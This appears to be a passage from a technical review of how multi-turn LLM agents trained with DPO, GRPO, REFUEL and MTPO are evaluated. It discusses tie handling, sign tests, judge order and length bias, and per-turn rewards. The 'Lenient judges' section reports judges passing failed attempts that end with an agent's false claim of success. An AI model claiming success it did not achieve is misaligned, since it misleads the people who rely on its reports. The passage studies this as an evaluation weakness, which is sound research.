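The tests covered 100 diagrams, which gives 400 judgments for each pair of models. Each model's published rates combine its results against all seven others, four of which are untrained baselines. The table shows these rates in per cent for drawings from one of the generators.

| Training | Human, ties as 0 | Human, ½ | Human, 1 | GPT-5, ties as 0 | GPT-5, ½ | GPT-5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
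| Offline GRPO | 61 | 66 | 72 | 55 | 61 | 66 |
| Online GRPO | 60 | 65 | 70 | 54 | 61 | 67 |
| DPO | 57 | 64 | 71 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning | 38 | 48 | 57 | 37 | 48 | 59 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, offline GRPO leads if ties count as zero, the two GRPO versions are level if ties count as half a win, and online GRPO leads if ties count as wins. With human judges, DPO overtakes online GRPO when ties count as wins. These gaps of a point or two are too small to rank the three methods.

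DPO beats fine-tuning however ties are counted, but its lead shrinks as ties count for more. In GPT-5's judgments, the lead is 17 points if ties count as nothing, 11 if they count as half a win and 6 if they count as wins. This is because the fine-tuned model tied in 22 per cent of its comparisons, and DPO in 11 per cent.

Ties were even more common when Sun and colleagues compared three versions of their agent, trained on clear, vague or noisy answers. Human judges declared a tie in 47 per cent of the comparisons involving the clear-answer version. Its win rate was 29 per cent if ties counted as zero, 53 per cent if they counted as half a win, and 76 per cent if they counted as a win. It ranked second of the three versions when ties counted as zero and first otherwise.

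The paper gives a standard error of at most 2.5 points, based on 400 judgments per pair. That limit is probably too low, because the judgments cover only 100 diagrams, and the four judgments of each diagram are likely to be similar. If they always agreed, the limit would be 5 points.

### When almost every task is a tie

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents that translate a problem into formal logic, run it through the Z3 solver and correct their work over several turns. They fine-tuned models of three sizes on a teacher's successful attempts, then applied DPO to whole trajectories. Each model made four attempts at each of 7,254 problems.

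The counts cover the problems that one trained model solved in at least one of its four attempts and the other failed in all four. The last column gives the result of a sign test on these counts.

| Model size | Only DPO solved | Only fine-tuning solved | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 25 | 8 | 7,221 | 0.005 |
| 9 billion | 13 | 8 | 7,233 | 0.38 |
| 27 billion | 7 | 0 | 7,247 | 0.016 |

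The lead is significant for the smallest and largest models, even after correcting for three tests, but not for the middle one. The 7-to-0 split is more convincing than the 13-to-8 split, despite involving a third as many problems, because the same side won all seven.

A statistically significant improvement can still be tiny. At 4 billion parameters, DPO solved 17 more of the 7,254 problems than the baseline did, or 0.2 per cent of them. Its win rate is 0.3 per cent if ties count as losses, 50.1 per cent if they count as half a win, 99.9 per cent if they count as wins and 76 per cent if they are left out. Anyone who saw only the 76 per cent figure would greatly overestimate the benefit.

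There are so many ties because these models easily get at least one of four attempts right. Both 4-billion-parameter models did so on 7,213 problems. The difference is clearer when all four attempts must be correct, with DPO at 91.7 per cent and fine-tuning at 89.2 per cent. DPO mainly made the model more reliable here, which is hardly visible when one correct attempt is enough.

In another comparison, Ganguly and colleagues gave the win on each problem to the model with more correct attempts out of four. By this finer measure, the 4-billion-parameter DPO model beat the untrained 9-billion-parameter model on 840 problems, lost on 361 and tied on 6,053. It won 70 per cent of the problems that weren't ties, a lead far too large to be chance, but five problems in six were still ties.

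### Order and length in judged comparisons

The sign test treats every verdict as correct. Judges make mistakes, though, and some of those mistakes consistently favour one side.

The order in which a judge sees the two attempts is a well-known source of error. Suppose a judge prefers the trained agent in 40 of 100 comparisons and the baseline in 30, regardless of order, and picks whichever attempt comes first in the other 30. The agent wins 70 to 30 if its attempt always comes first, and loses 40 to 60 if it always comes second.

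Recent studies disagree about how serious order bias still is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs. After allowing for verdicts that change when a judge sees the same prompt again, swapping changed 37 per cent of verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 per cent from GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6 per cent from each of five judges from 2026. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also found almost no order bias in five judges slightly older than the 2026 ones. It gave them pairs of identical answers and allowed them to call a tie.

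*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had LLM judges choose between two news summaries of equal length. Swapping the order reversed 24 to 53 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The summary next to the article usually benefited, whether it came first or second. *BayesJudge* (2026) likewise found large differences between judges. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and the second text benefited in 794 of them.

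How similar the two texts are may explain much of the disagreement. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, and their judges could not call a tie. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two models of clearly different strength, and the same model won in either order. Preference training often changes an agent only modestly, so comparing the trained agent with its starting point is more like comparing Zarei and colleagues' summaries.

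The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Soumik keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise counts the pair as a tie. The 100 comparisons above then give 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares whole multi-turn conversations, instead averages the win rate over the two orders. This gives 55 per cent, because each pair whose verdict changes with the order counts as half a win.

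Treating reversed verdicts as ties loses little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), when swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict, the first verdict had matched the reference answer in 47 to 51 per cent of pairs, which is about chance level. It matched in 60 to 69 per cent of the other pairs.

Simply giving the judge an "equal" option is less reliable. Zarei and colleagues found that it increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, often because a judge called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. Combining the option with a written analysis before the verdict reduced disagreement by 44 to 65 per cent when judges assessed each criterion separately. But the judges then called at least half of the comparisons equal in both orders, and consistently picked a winner in only 9 to 29 per cent. With so many ties, the win rate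 depends largely on how ties are counted.

Length bias is a harder problem because swapping the order doesn't remove it. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74 per cent of the decided comparisons, but only 57 per cent once all summaries had to meet a fixed length. The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. When Soumik padded answers without improving them, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 judges, and all five tended to mark an answer down for padding.

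A change in length can therefore look like a change in quality when preference-trained agents are compared. Sequent-Prover's DPO models, for example, used fewer tokens than the fine-tuned ones, which some judges would reward and others penalise. Formatting can have a similar effect. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, while two human readers showed only a slight preference. Researchers can reduce these effects by fixing the length and format of what the judge reads, or they can at least publish each agent's average length.

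A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pairs at the same settings. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 2.9 per cent of one judge's verdicts changed on a rerun.

### Lenient judges

When a judge decides whether a single attempt succeeded, it most often errs by accepting a failure. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and about two for every one even among the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so a failed attempt that ended with a claim of success often passed.

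*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from false ones on τ²-bench. The measure was the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen true success above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 if the judge guesses. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, and giving the judge the full task specification didn't help.

A judge's leniency matters more when it raises one agent's score more than the other's. If two agents each succeed on half of their tasks, but the judge accepts 30 per cent of one agent's failures and 20 per cent of the other's, their measured success rates are 65 and 60 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the judge.

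*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 1,106 attempts by four web agents and found that the stronger the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failures as successes. A trained agent could therefore gain an unfair advantage over its baseline. But the judges also accepted more failures on tasks that other agents had solved. This tends to favour weaker agents, which fail more of those tasks, so the overall effect on a particular comparison is hard to predict.

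Some judges are much more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge for each of six collections of phone tasks was right 88 to 99 per cent of the time. The errors included successes that the judge missed, for instance because the final screenshot didn't show a changed setting. Accuracy this high may be enough to detect a 20-point gain, but not to confirm a 2-point one.

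The best remedy is to check the outcome in the environment where possible, and to have people review a sample of the judge's verdicts where it isn't. Even an automatic check may measure too little. When *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) also required agents to follow the correct procedure in retail customer-service tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79 to 58 per cent, Kimi-K2's from 61 to 27 and Mistral's from 68 to 16, which put Mistral behind Kimi-K2. The procedure check used a judge, and people who reviewed a sample of its assessments found 89 per cent of them correct.

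### Judged quality against verified success

Because of these faults, ratings and verified outcomes may not rank training methods in the same order. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same conversations. In its benchmark, two agents with private information have to agree on a practical plan, such as how to split a bill or when to meet. Each agent then records the plan separately.

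A program checks that the two records match and that the plan meets both sides' private conditions. A language-model judge checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that neither agent falsely claimed the authority to approve it. A conversation that passes both checks counts as a verified success. Separately, a judge rates each conversation out of 10 on SOTOPIA's goal scale.

Across thirteen models, 36 per cent of the conversations with a goal rating of 8 or more were not verified successes. Goal ratings and verified success rates still ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 (1 would mean the same order), but there were some large exceptions. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 to 9.54) but a much lower verified success rate (52 per cent to 83 per cent).

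The agreement disappeared when Kang and colleagues compared ways of training one model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows five of the nine versions they tested. PaCPO is their own online reinforcement-learning method, which rewards the turns that lead to a workable plan.

| Training | Goal rating | Believability rating | Verified success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.47 | 6.31 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.35 | 6.62 | 25.8 |
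| GRPO | 7.83 | 6.62 | 26.3 |
| PaCPO | 7.83 | 6.70 | 28.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then PaCPO | 7.29 | 7.03 | 31.7 |

The version with the highest verified success had the lowest goal rating. Across all nine versions, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.2. This figure is imprecise because each version was trained once and tested on 240 tasks, and the differences between methods are small. PaCPO, for example, leads GRPO by only five tasks. But the last version succeeded on 27 more tasks than the untrained model, which is unlikely to be chance, and goal ratings would not have shown this improvement. The believability rating, which measures how natural the agent seems, did show it.

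Verified success also involves judgement, because half of the check depends on a language model. When a second judge reviewed 240 of the same conversations, it agreed with the first on 90 per cent. The second judge was more lenient wherever they differed, and passed 40 per cent of the conversations, while the first passed 30 per cent.

Kang and colleagues also asked two experts whether PaCPO or the untrained model gave more helpful answers in 24 pairs of conversations. PaCPO won 8 and lost 5. The experts called 3 pairs similar and found both agents inadequate in the other 8. The sign test gives $p=0.58$, so this is weak evidence that the experts preferred PaCPO. Separating the two kinds of tie is useful because "equally good" and "equally bad" have very different implications for anyone considering the agent.

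These results are a reason for caution about the SOTOPIA experiments with SDPO, ETO and DMPO, which used only ratings. A goal score that is 0.1 or 0.2 higher may not mean that more conversations ended in a plan that works.

### What a report should state

A win rate depends first on the baseline. In a further test on five difficult benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues compared their 4-billion-parameter DPO model with the fine-tuned model it started from, and with a version of that starting model fine-tuned further using the same amount of computation as DPO. The DPO model got all four attempts right on 43.9 per cent of problems, compared with 40.9 per cent for the starting model and 44.0 per cent for the version with extra fine-tuning. Its accuracy per attempt was slightly higher than that of the extra fine-tuning version, at 60.3 per cent compared with 59.1. If the DPO model had been compared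 only with the starting model, its whole gain would have seemed to come from learning from preferences.

A report should give the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and the rule for calling a tie, including any tolerance, so that readers can calculate other rates. For judged comparisons, it should name the judge and explain how the researchers handled the order in which the judge saw the two outputs.

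The number of training runs, or seeds, matters because a sign test compares only two particular trained models. It can show that one is better than the other, but not that training them again would give the same result. ETO's unstable results on τ-bench show how much results can vary between training runs.

The number of tasks limits what the comparison can detect. If the true rates were 35 per cent wins, 25 per cent losses and 40 per cent ties, as in the invented case, researchers would need about 460 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, but WebShop's usual test set has only 200. The interval should treat the task as the unit, because several judgments of one task are not independent.

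A complete statement for the invented case could be short: "The agent won 70 of 200 tasks, lost 50 and tied 80 against a baseline with equal training compute. Only equal rewards counted as ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the agent's win rate was 55 per cent (95 per cent interval 49.7 to 60.3). Each model was trained once."

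## How gains change from turn to turn

A single win rate for a conversation can hide a gain that fades, since an agent might beat the baseline on the first turn and fall behind by the fifth. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Regressing the Relative Future* by comparing agents with their baseline at each of five turns. DPO on other models' conversations did best at the start. Their own method, REFUEL, which trains on conversations that the agent itself began, did best near the end.

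### Training on someone else's conversation

The simplest way to apply DPO to a collection of conversations is to treat everything before the last answer as one long prompt and train the model only on that answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues did this in the original DPO paper.

A first answer depends only on the user's question, so an improvement there carries over directly from training to use. By the fifth turn, the history contains four of the agent's own replies and the user's reactions to them, whereas in training another model wrote those replies. This mismatch is covariate shift again, and it grows with every reply the agent adds. Training on last answers also fails to teach the agent the value of a reply that helps later, such as a question that clears up what the user wants, because nothing follows a last answer.

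Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on the damage from unfamiliar histories. Let $\varepsilon_i$ measure how far the trained policy's reply probabilities in turn $i$, counted from 0, differ from those of the model that wrote the conversations. If a conversation has $H$ turns and each can earn a reward of at most $R_{\max}$, the two policies' expected total rewards differ by at most

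$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Early deviations count most because they change the history in every later turn. If the deviation is $\varepsilon$ in each turn, the sum is $15\varepsilon$ for 5 turns and $55\varepsilon$ for 10.

This quadratic limit applies to gains as well as losses, so a large limit doesn't imply that the new policy is worse than the old one. Part of the quadratic growth comes from adding up a separate reward for every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the same argument gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns.

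### Two replies from the same point

REFUEL builds each training pair from two conversations with a shared beginning:

1. The agent talks with a simulated user for a random number of turns, from one to five.
2. The researchers pick one of those turns at random and return to the point just before the agent's reply.
3. The agent writes another reply and carries on with the user to the same final turn.
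4. A reward model scores both conversations as wholes.

Researchers can easily return to an earlier point in a text conversation by feeding the partial conversation back into the model. In REFUEL, the current agent writes the shared history and both replies. IPR and CSO also play out alternatives from a shared state, but they take some of their actions from an expert or a stronger model.

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the current policy and $Q(s,a)$ the average final reward if the agent gives reply $a$ in state $s$ and then continues with $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Each round of training looks for a policy that raises this value without moving far from the current one:

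$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The same algebra as in DPO gives the solution, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, and solving it for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

The second reply, $a'$, starts from the same state and therefore has the same partition function. Subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

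$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

A user who responds at random doesn't disturb this step, because $Q$ already averages over the user's later messages.

Nobody knows $Q$ exactly, but the final reward of a single playthrough equals it on average. REFUEL therefore fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in final reward by least squares. If $r(e)$ and $r(e')$ are the rewards of the two conversations, the loss is

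$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\rho(a)-\rho(a')]-[r(e)-r(e')]\big)^2\Big],\qquad \rho(a)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

A least-squares fit settles on averages, so the user's luck makes the training signal noisier but doesn't bias it.

Suppose one reply leads to success 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward difference in a single pair is 1 in 36 per cent of cases, 0 in 48 per cent and −1 in 16 per cent. Its mean is 0.2, the true gap in $Q$, but its standard deviation is 0.69, so the model has to average over many similar states. DPO would drop the ties and use only which reply won. Its best-fitting margin would be $\log(0.36/0.16)=0.81$, which favours the better reply but is about four times the true gap.

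After each round, the newly trained agent replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and holds new conversations. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose states and replies are well covered by the training conversations, if the regression is accurate on average. This guarantee does not extend to policies that converse in ways the agent never tries.

### Win rates over five turns

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems and general requests, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 playing the user. To test the agents, they had each one hold 500 five-turn conversations with the same simulated user. GPT-4 then compared these conversations with ones held by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had to choose a winner each time. It was instructed to judge the dialogues as a whole, so the win rate for turn 5 probably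 reflects all five turns and not only the fifth reply.

The table gives win rates in per cent. REBEL is an earlier single-turn method with the same regression loss as REFUEL. "Old" histories come from the existing dataset, and "own" histories come from the agent's conversations with the simulated user. In the first row, both replies also come from the dataset, while the other trained agents write their own.

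| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, old histories | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 |
| DPO, all turns, old histories | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| REBEL, last turn, old histories | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| REBEL, last turn, own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| REBEL, all turns, old histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
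| REFUEL, first round | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

With 500 verdicts, each rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A rate must differ from 50 per cent by about 4.4 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and two rates must differ by about 6 points if we treat them as independent.

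| Comparison | Difference in points | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| First-round REFUEL and the baseline, turn 5 | +9.4 | 4.2 |
| First-round REFUEL and all-turn DPO, turn 5 | +10.2 | 3.2 |
| First-round REFUEL and all-turn REBEL, turn 5 | +4.8 | 1.5 |
| First-round REFUEL and Llama-3.1-70B, turn 5 | +4.0 | 1.3 |
| All-turn DPO, from turn 1 to turn 5 | −8.2 | 2.6 |
| Last-turn DPO, from turn 1 to turn 5 | −4.4 | 1.4 |
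| First-round REFUEL, from turn 1 to turn 5 | +4.8 | 1.5 |

REFUEL's lead over the baseline and DPO at turn 5 and the decline of all-turn DPO both hold up after accounting for sampling error. REFUEL's rise could be chance. The difference between the two trends is better supported, because REFUEL gained 4.8 points and all-turn DPO lost 8.2, a gap of 13 points, or about 2.9 standard errors. Last-turn DPO was clearly worse than the untrained model at turns 3 and 4 but recovered at turn 5.

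These tests are somewhat conservative for changes over time. Turns 1 and 5 come from the same conversations, so their verdicts are probably positively correlated, which would reduce the standard error of the difference. REFUEL's rise would be statistically significant if that correlation were above about 0.4.

The evidence is weaker that the trained 8-billion-parameter model overtakes the 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations. The smaller model leads by 3 to 4 points at turns 4 and 5, which could be due to chance, while the larger model leads by nearly 16 points at turn 1. The win rates are also measured against a baseline that may get worse as a conversation goes on, so a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent's replies improve.

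REBEL provides the best evidence that histories matter. Switching its last-turn training from old histories to the agent's own raised the rate at turn 5 from 48.4 to 57.8 per cent, a gain of about 3 standard errors. REFUEL also adds rewards from later turns, but the further gain of 1.6 points at turn 5 is too small to establish that these rewards help.

The switch also changed the mix of conversation lengths. In the old data, 54 per cent of conversations had one turn and about 3 per cent had five, while the new conversations were spread evenly over the five lengths. Out of 64,100 training examples, REFUEL therefore had about 12,700 with five turns, and all-turn DPO had about 2,000. The extra training on long conversations could explain much of the gain in later turns, regardless of who wrote the replies. Training on old histories with an even mix of lengths would separate the two explanations.

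Gao and colleagues also noticed that the other agents tended to redo a calculation from scratch at every turn, while REFUEL's agent built on what it had already written. Its replies are shorter as a result, but not always correct. In a printed example about tiling a floor, it converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm.

### Questions fixed in advance

In a second setting, Gao and colleagues took the users' questions from existing conversations and kept them the same whatever the agent answered. This setup needs no simulated user, but the agent's replies still accumulate in the history. They used UltraInteract again, along with Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared 500 whole conversations with those of the original model.

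| Method | Anthropic (%) | UltraInteract (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last turn, old histories | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL, last turn, own histories | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL, all turns, old histories | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

REFUEL leads the next method by 6.2 points (about 2.3 standard errors) on UltraInteract and by 2.6 points (only about one standard error) on the Anthropic data. The 34.4 per cent result looks like it came from a failed training run, so it is poor evidence about old histories in general.

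Gao and colleagues don't give separate rates for each turn, so their results can't be used to confirm the pattern over turns in this setting. The conversations in the UltraInteract data were also mostly short (59 per cent had a single turn and 0.3 per cent had five), so most of the comparison used conversations in which covariate shift hardly arises.

### Preferences between whole conversations

REFUEL needs a reward model that scores each conversation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) propose multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), which works directly with preferences between two complete conversations.

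The MTPO paper argues that raters can't reliably judge a reply before they know what follows. A seller's high asking price may seem like a mistake, but it could be the first move in a good negotiation. MTPO also drops the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a hidden reward explains every preference, because no reward can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, known as a Nash equilibrium.

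To train single replies towards that goal, MTPO needs a value for each one. Let $P(e\succ\pi')$ be the chance that a judge prefers conversation $e$ to one produced by policy $\pi'$. The value of reply $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(e\succ\pi')-\alpha\sum_{k\ge t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)[s_k]\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The conversation $e$ continues from $s$, but the rival conversation starts from the beginning. Suppose a teacher has already lost a student's attention, and two possible replies would give the lesson a 20 or a 10 per cent chance of beating a fresh one. A direct comparison would reveal only that the first reply is better. The values also reveal that the lesson is going badly.

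The agent serves as its own rival, so $\pi'$ is the current policy. In each round, the update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. Shani and colleagues prove that this rule converges to the equilibrium when the method can store a separate probability for every state and reply. For language models they use an approximation. A preference model compares pairs of fresh conversations, and a second network estimates one value per turn. MTPO is therefore a form of online reinforcement learning, with more machinery than DPO or REFUEL.

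In the main experiment, the agent plays a teacher who has to explain a topic, such as the periodic table, to a simulated student without knowing how the student prefers to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original lessons and supplied the preferences. The agents are T5 models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

The two comparison methods use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on preferences and then trains an agent on the reward model's scores. One uses judgments of two replies at the same turn, and the other uses judgments of whole lessons. Both are compared with a variant of MTPO that plays against a mixture of the current and reference policies. The table gives the average preference, in per cent, for this variant's lessons over those of each opponent. Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 lessons for each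 entry.

| Opponent | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| RLHF, feedback on single turns | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| RLHF, feedback on whole lessons | 71.2 | 86.1 |

Feedback on whole lessons also improved ordinary RLHF, which beat RLHF with turn-by-turn feedback in 54.8 per cent of comparisons for the smaller model and 82.0 per cent for the larger. These margins are far too large to be chance, but Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so an agent that learned to match its preferences would do well even if students learned no more from the agent.

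Shani and colleagues also tried turn-by-turn feedback in which the judge saw both replies played out to the end of the lesson. With a smaller model as the judge, RLHF on this feedback won 48.5 per cent of comparisons with RLHF on direct judgments of replies, and 40.8 per cent of comparisons with RLHF on whole lessons. Shani and colleagues point out that such feedback goes out of date as the policy changes during training. REFUEL also plays out two replies, but it collects new pairs in each round, so this result is little evidence against it.

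In a second task, the agent sells cars, and its reward is the sale price. With direct access to the true outcome, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 58.4 and MTPO 57.1. When learning from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. The intervals are only 0.2 to 0.3 either way over five training runs, so the gaps are all clear except the one between 58.4 and 58.6. Both experiments support judging whole conversations, but neither gives results by turn, so they don't show whether MTPO's advantage grows or shrinks during a conversation.

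### Newer tests with simulated and real users

Research from 2026 confirms that models perform worse as a conversation goes on and that multi-turn training can slow this decline. It is still unclear whether the agent has to generate the histories it is trained on.

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same request twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns. GPT-4 had written the earlier replies, and the score was the win rate against GPT-4's answer to the request alone. After DPO on single-turn pairs only, Olmo 3 7B scored 42.8 per cent on requests alone and 37.4 per cent in conversation. Adding 20,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the DPO data raised these scores to 44.7 and 43.4 per cent, which cut the gap from 5.4 percentage points to 1.3. With the added data, the win rate was higher at every turn and fell more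 slowly as the conversation went on.

Other models had written the replies in those conversations, so histories written by other models can help in later turns when there are enough of them. The shortage of long conversations in the data for the methods compared with REFUEL therefore looks more important. However, the test doesn't measure how well Olmo continues from its own earlier replies, because the test histories were also fixed.

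In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, varying only the simulated user, which was either a model told to play a user or a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side, for at least five turns.

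The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the original model (95 per cent interval 54.3 to 61.8). The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 per cent, no better than chance, even though its score with that user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

In a test with simulated users, the gap between two such assistants stayed about the same throughout the conversation with a role-playing user. With the more realistic user, both assistants did worse in later turns, and the one trained on role-play declined much faster. Both had learned from their own conversations, so learning this way isn't enough to prevent a decline. With real people, the better assistant's lead also tended to grow over the turns, but the uncertainty intervals for single turns are wide. The participants' choices also determined how each conversation continued, so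 both assistants answered the same history.

The main reservation about REFUEL's rising win rate is that some of the late gain may come from learning how its simulated user behaves. That user was a model prompted to play a user, and the same model was used in both training and the test.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant one reply at a time on histories from real conversations, without a simulated user. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, this assistant won 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons with the assistants trained on role-play, and 49.3 per cent with the one trained on the fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this kind of training because it also tests single replies to fixed histories. In live conversations with five kinds of simulated user, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user scored higher than the one trained on single replies with all five,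 by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

In dialogue tasks, Wang, Yuan and colleagues found a clearer advantage from training on the agent's own live conversations rather than on fixed histories. Fine-tuning the simulated user on human conversations brought a further gain. In code generation, however, *COBALT* (2026) reports that training single steps on histories collected once was competitive with earlier results from online multi-turn training. Fixed histories may be less of a handicap in code generation because a program's output is more predictable than a person's next message.

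### Rewards for single turns

Several recent methods return to rewards for single turns, but derive them from what happens later in the conversation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a reward model whose score for a turn is a scaled log-ratio, as in DPO. The scores of all turns together have to predict the conversation's final outcome. The method then divides the final reward $R$ among the $K$ turns:

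$$R_k=R\cdot\frac{e^{g_k/\eta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{g_j/\eta}}$$

Here $g_k$ is the score of turn $k$, and $\eta$ now controls how evenly the method spreads the reward across turns. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $\eta=1$, the three turns receive 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the reward.

The tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with simulated users in maths tutoring, document writing and medical advice. The table shows results with GRPO. The tutoring column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the writing column gives the overlap with a target document. The medical column gives a language-model judge's score, which is zero for a wrong diagnosis and otherwise depends on the quality of the recommendation.

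| Source of the reward | Tutoring | Writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Turn weights from a language-model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Random turn weights | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Turn weights learned from outcomes | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

The learned weights did best in all three tasks. In tutoring and writing, they beat the judge's weights by half a point or less, so the main evidence for learning them comes from medical advice. Three experts also agreed on the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the learned scores matched their choices in 48 of 64 cases, compared with 16 expected by chance. These results are consistent with MTPO's argument for judging whole conversations, because the final outcome still determines the total reward.

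Two methods for emotional support base their turn rewards on a simulated user's state. *EIBench* (2026) rewards a reply when the user becomes less upset or more willing to engage. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to REFUEL because it returns the simulator to each state and plays the conversation forward from the agent's reply. Looking two turns ahead worked best, since a shorter horizon missed delayed effects and a longer one added too much noise from later replies. With the same total number of simulated turns, looking two turns ahead also beat giving every turn the whole conversation's reward. REFUEL always plays to the end, so a shorter horizon might reduce its noise too, but it would need a reward for unfinished conversations.

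These comparisons of reward methods use overall scores, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit comes in early or late turns. Rewarding each turn also doesn't always help. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), replacing one reward for the whole attempt with a simple reward per turn lowered Qwen3-4B's score on multi-turn tool use from 35.6 to 33.0. The reward formula may be the cause, because it turns a rating of exactly zero into a training signal of +0.5 and a rating just below zero into one of about −0.5. A tiny difference in rating around zero therefore decides whether training encourages or discourages the turn.

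## Where gains hold or vanish across environments, and how online reinforcement learning compares

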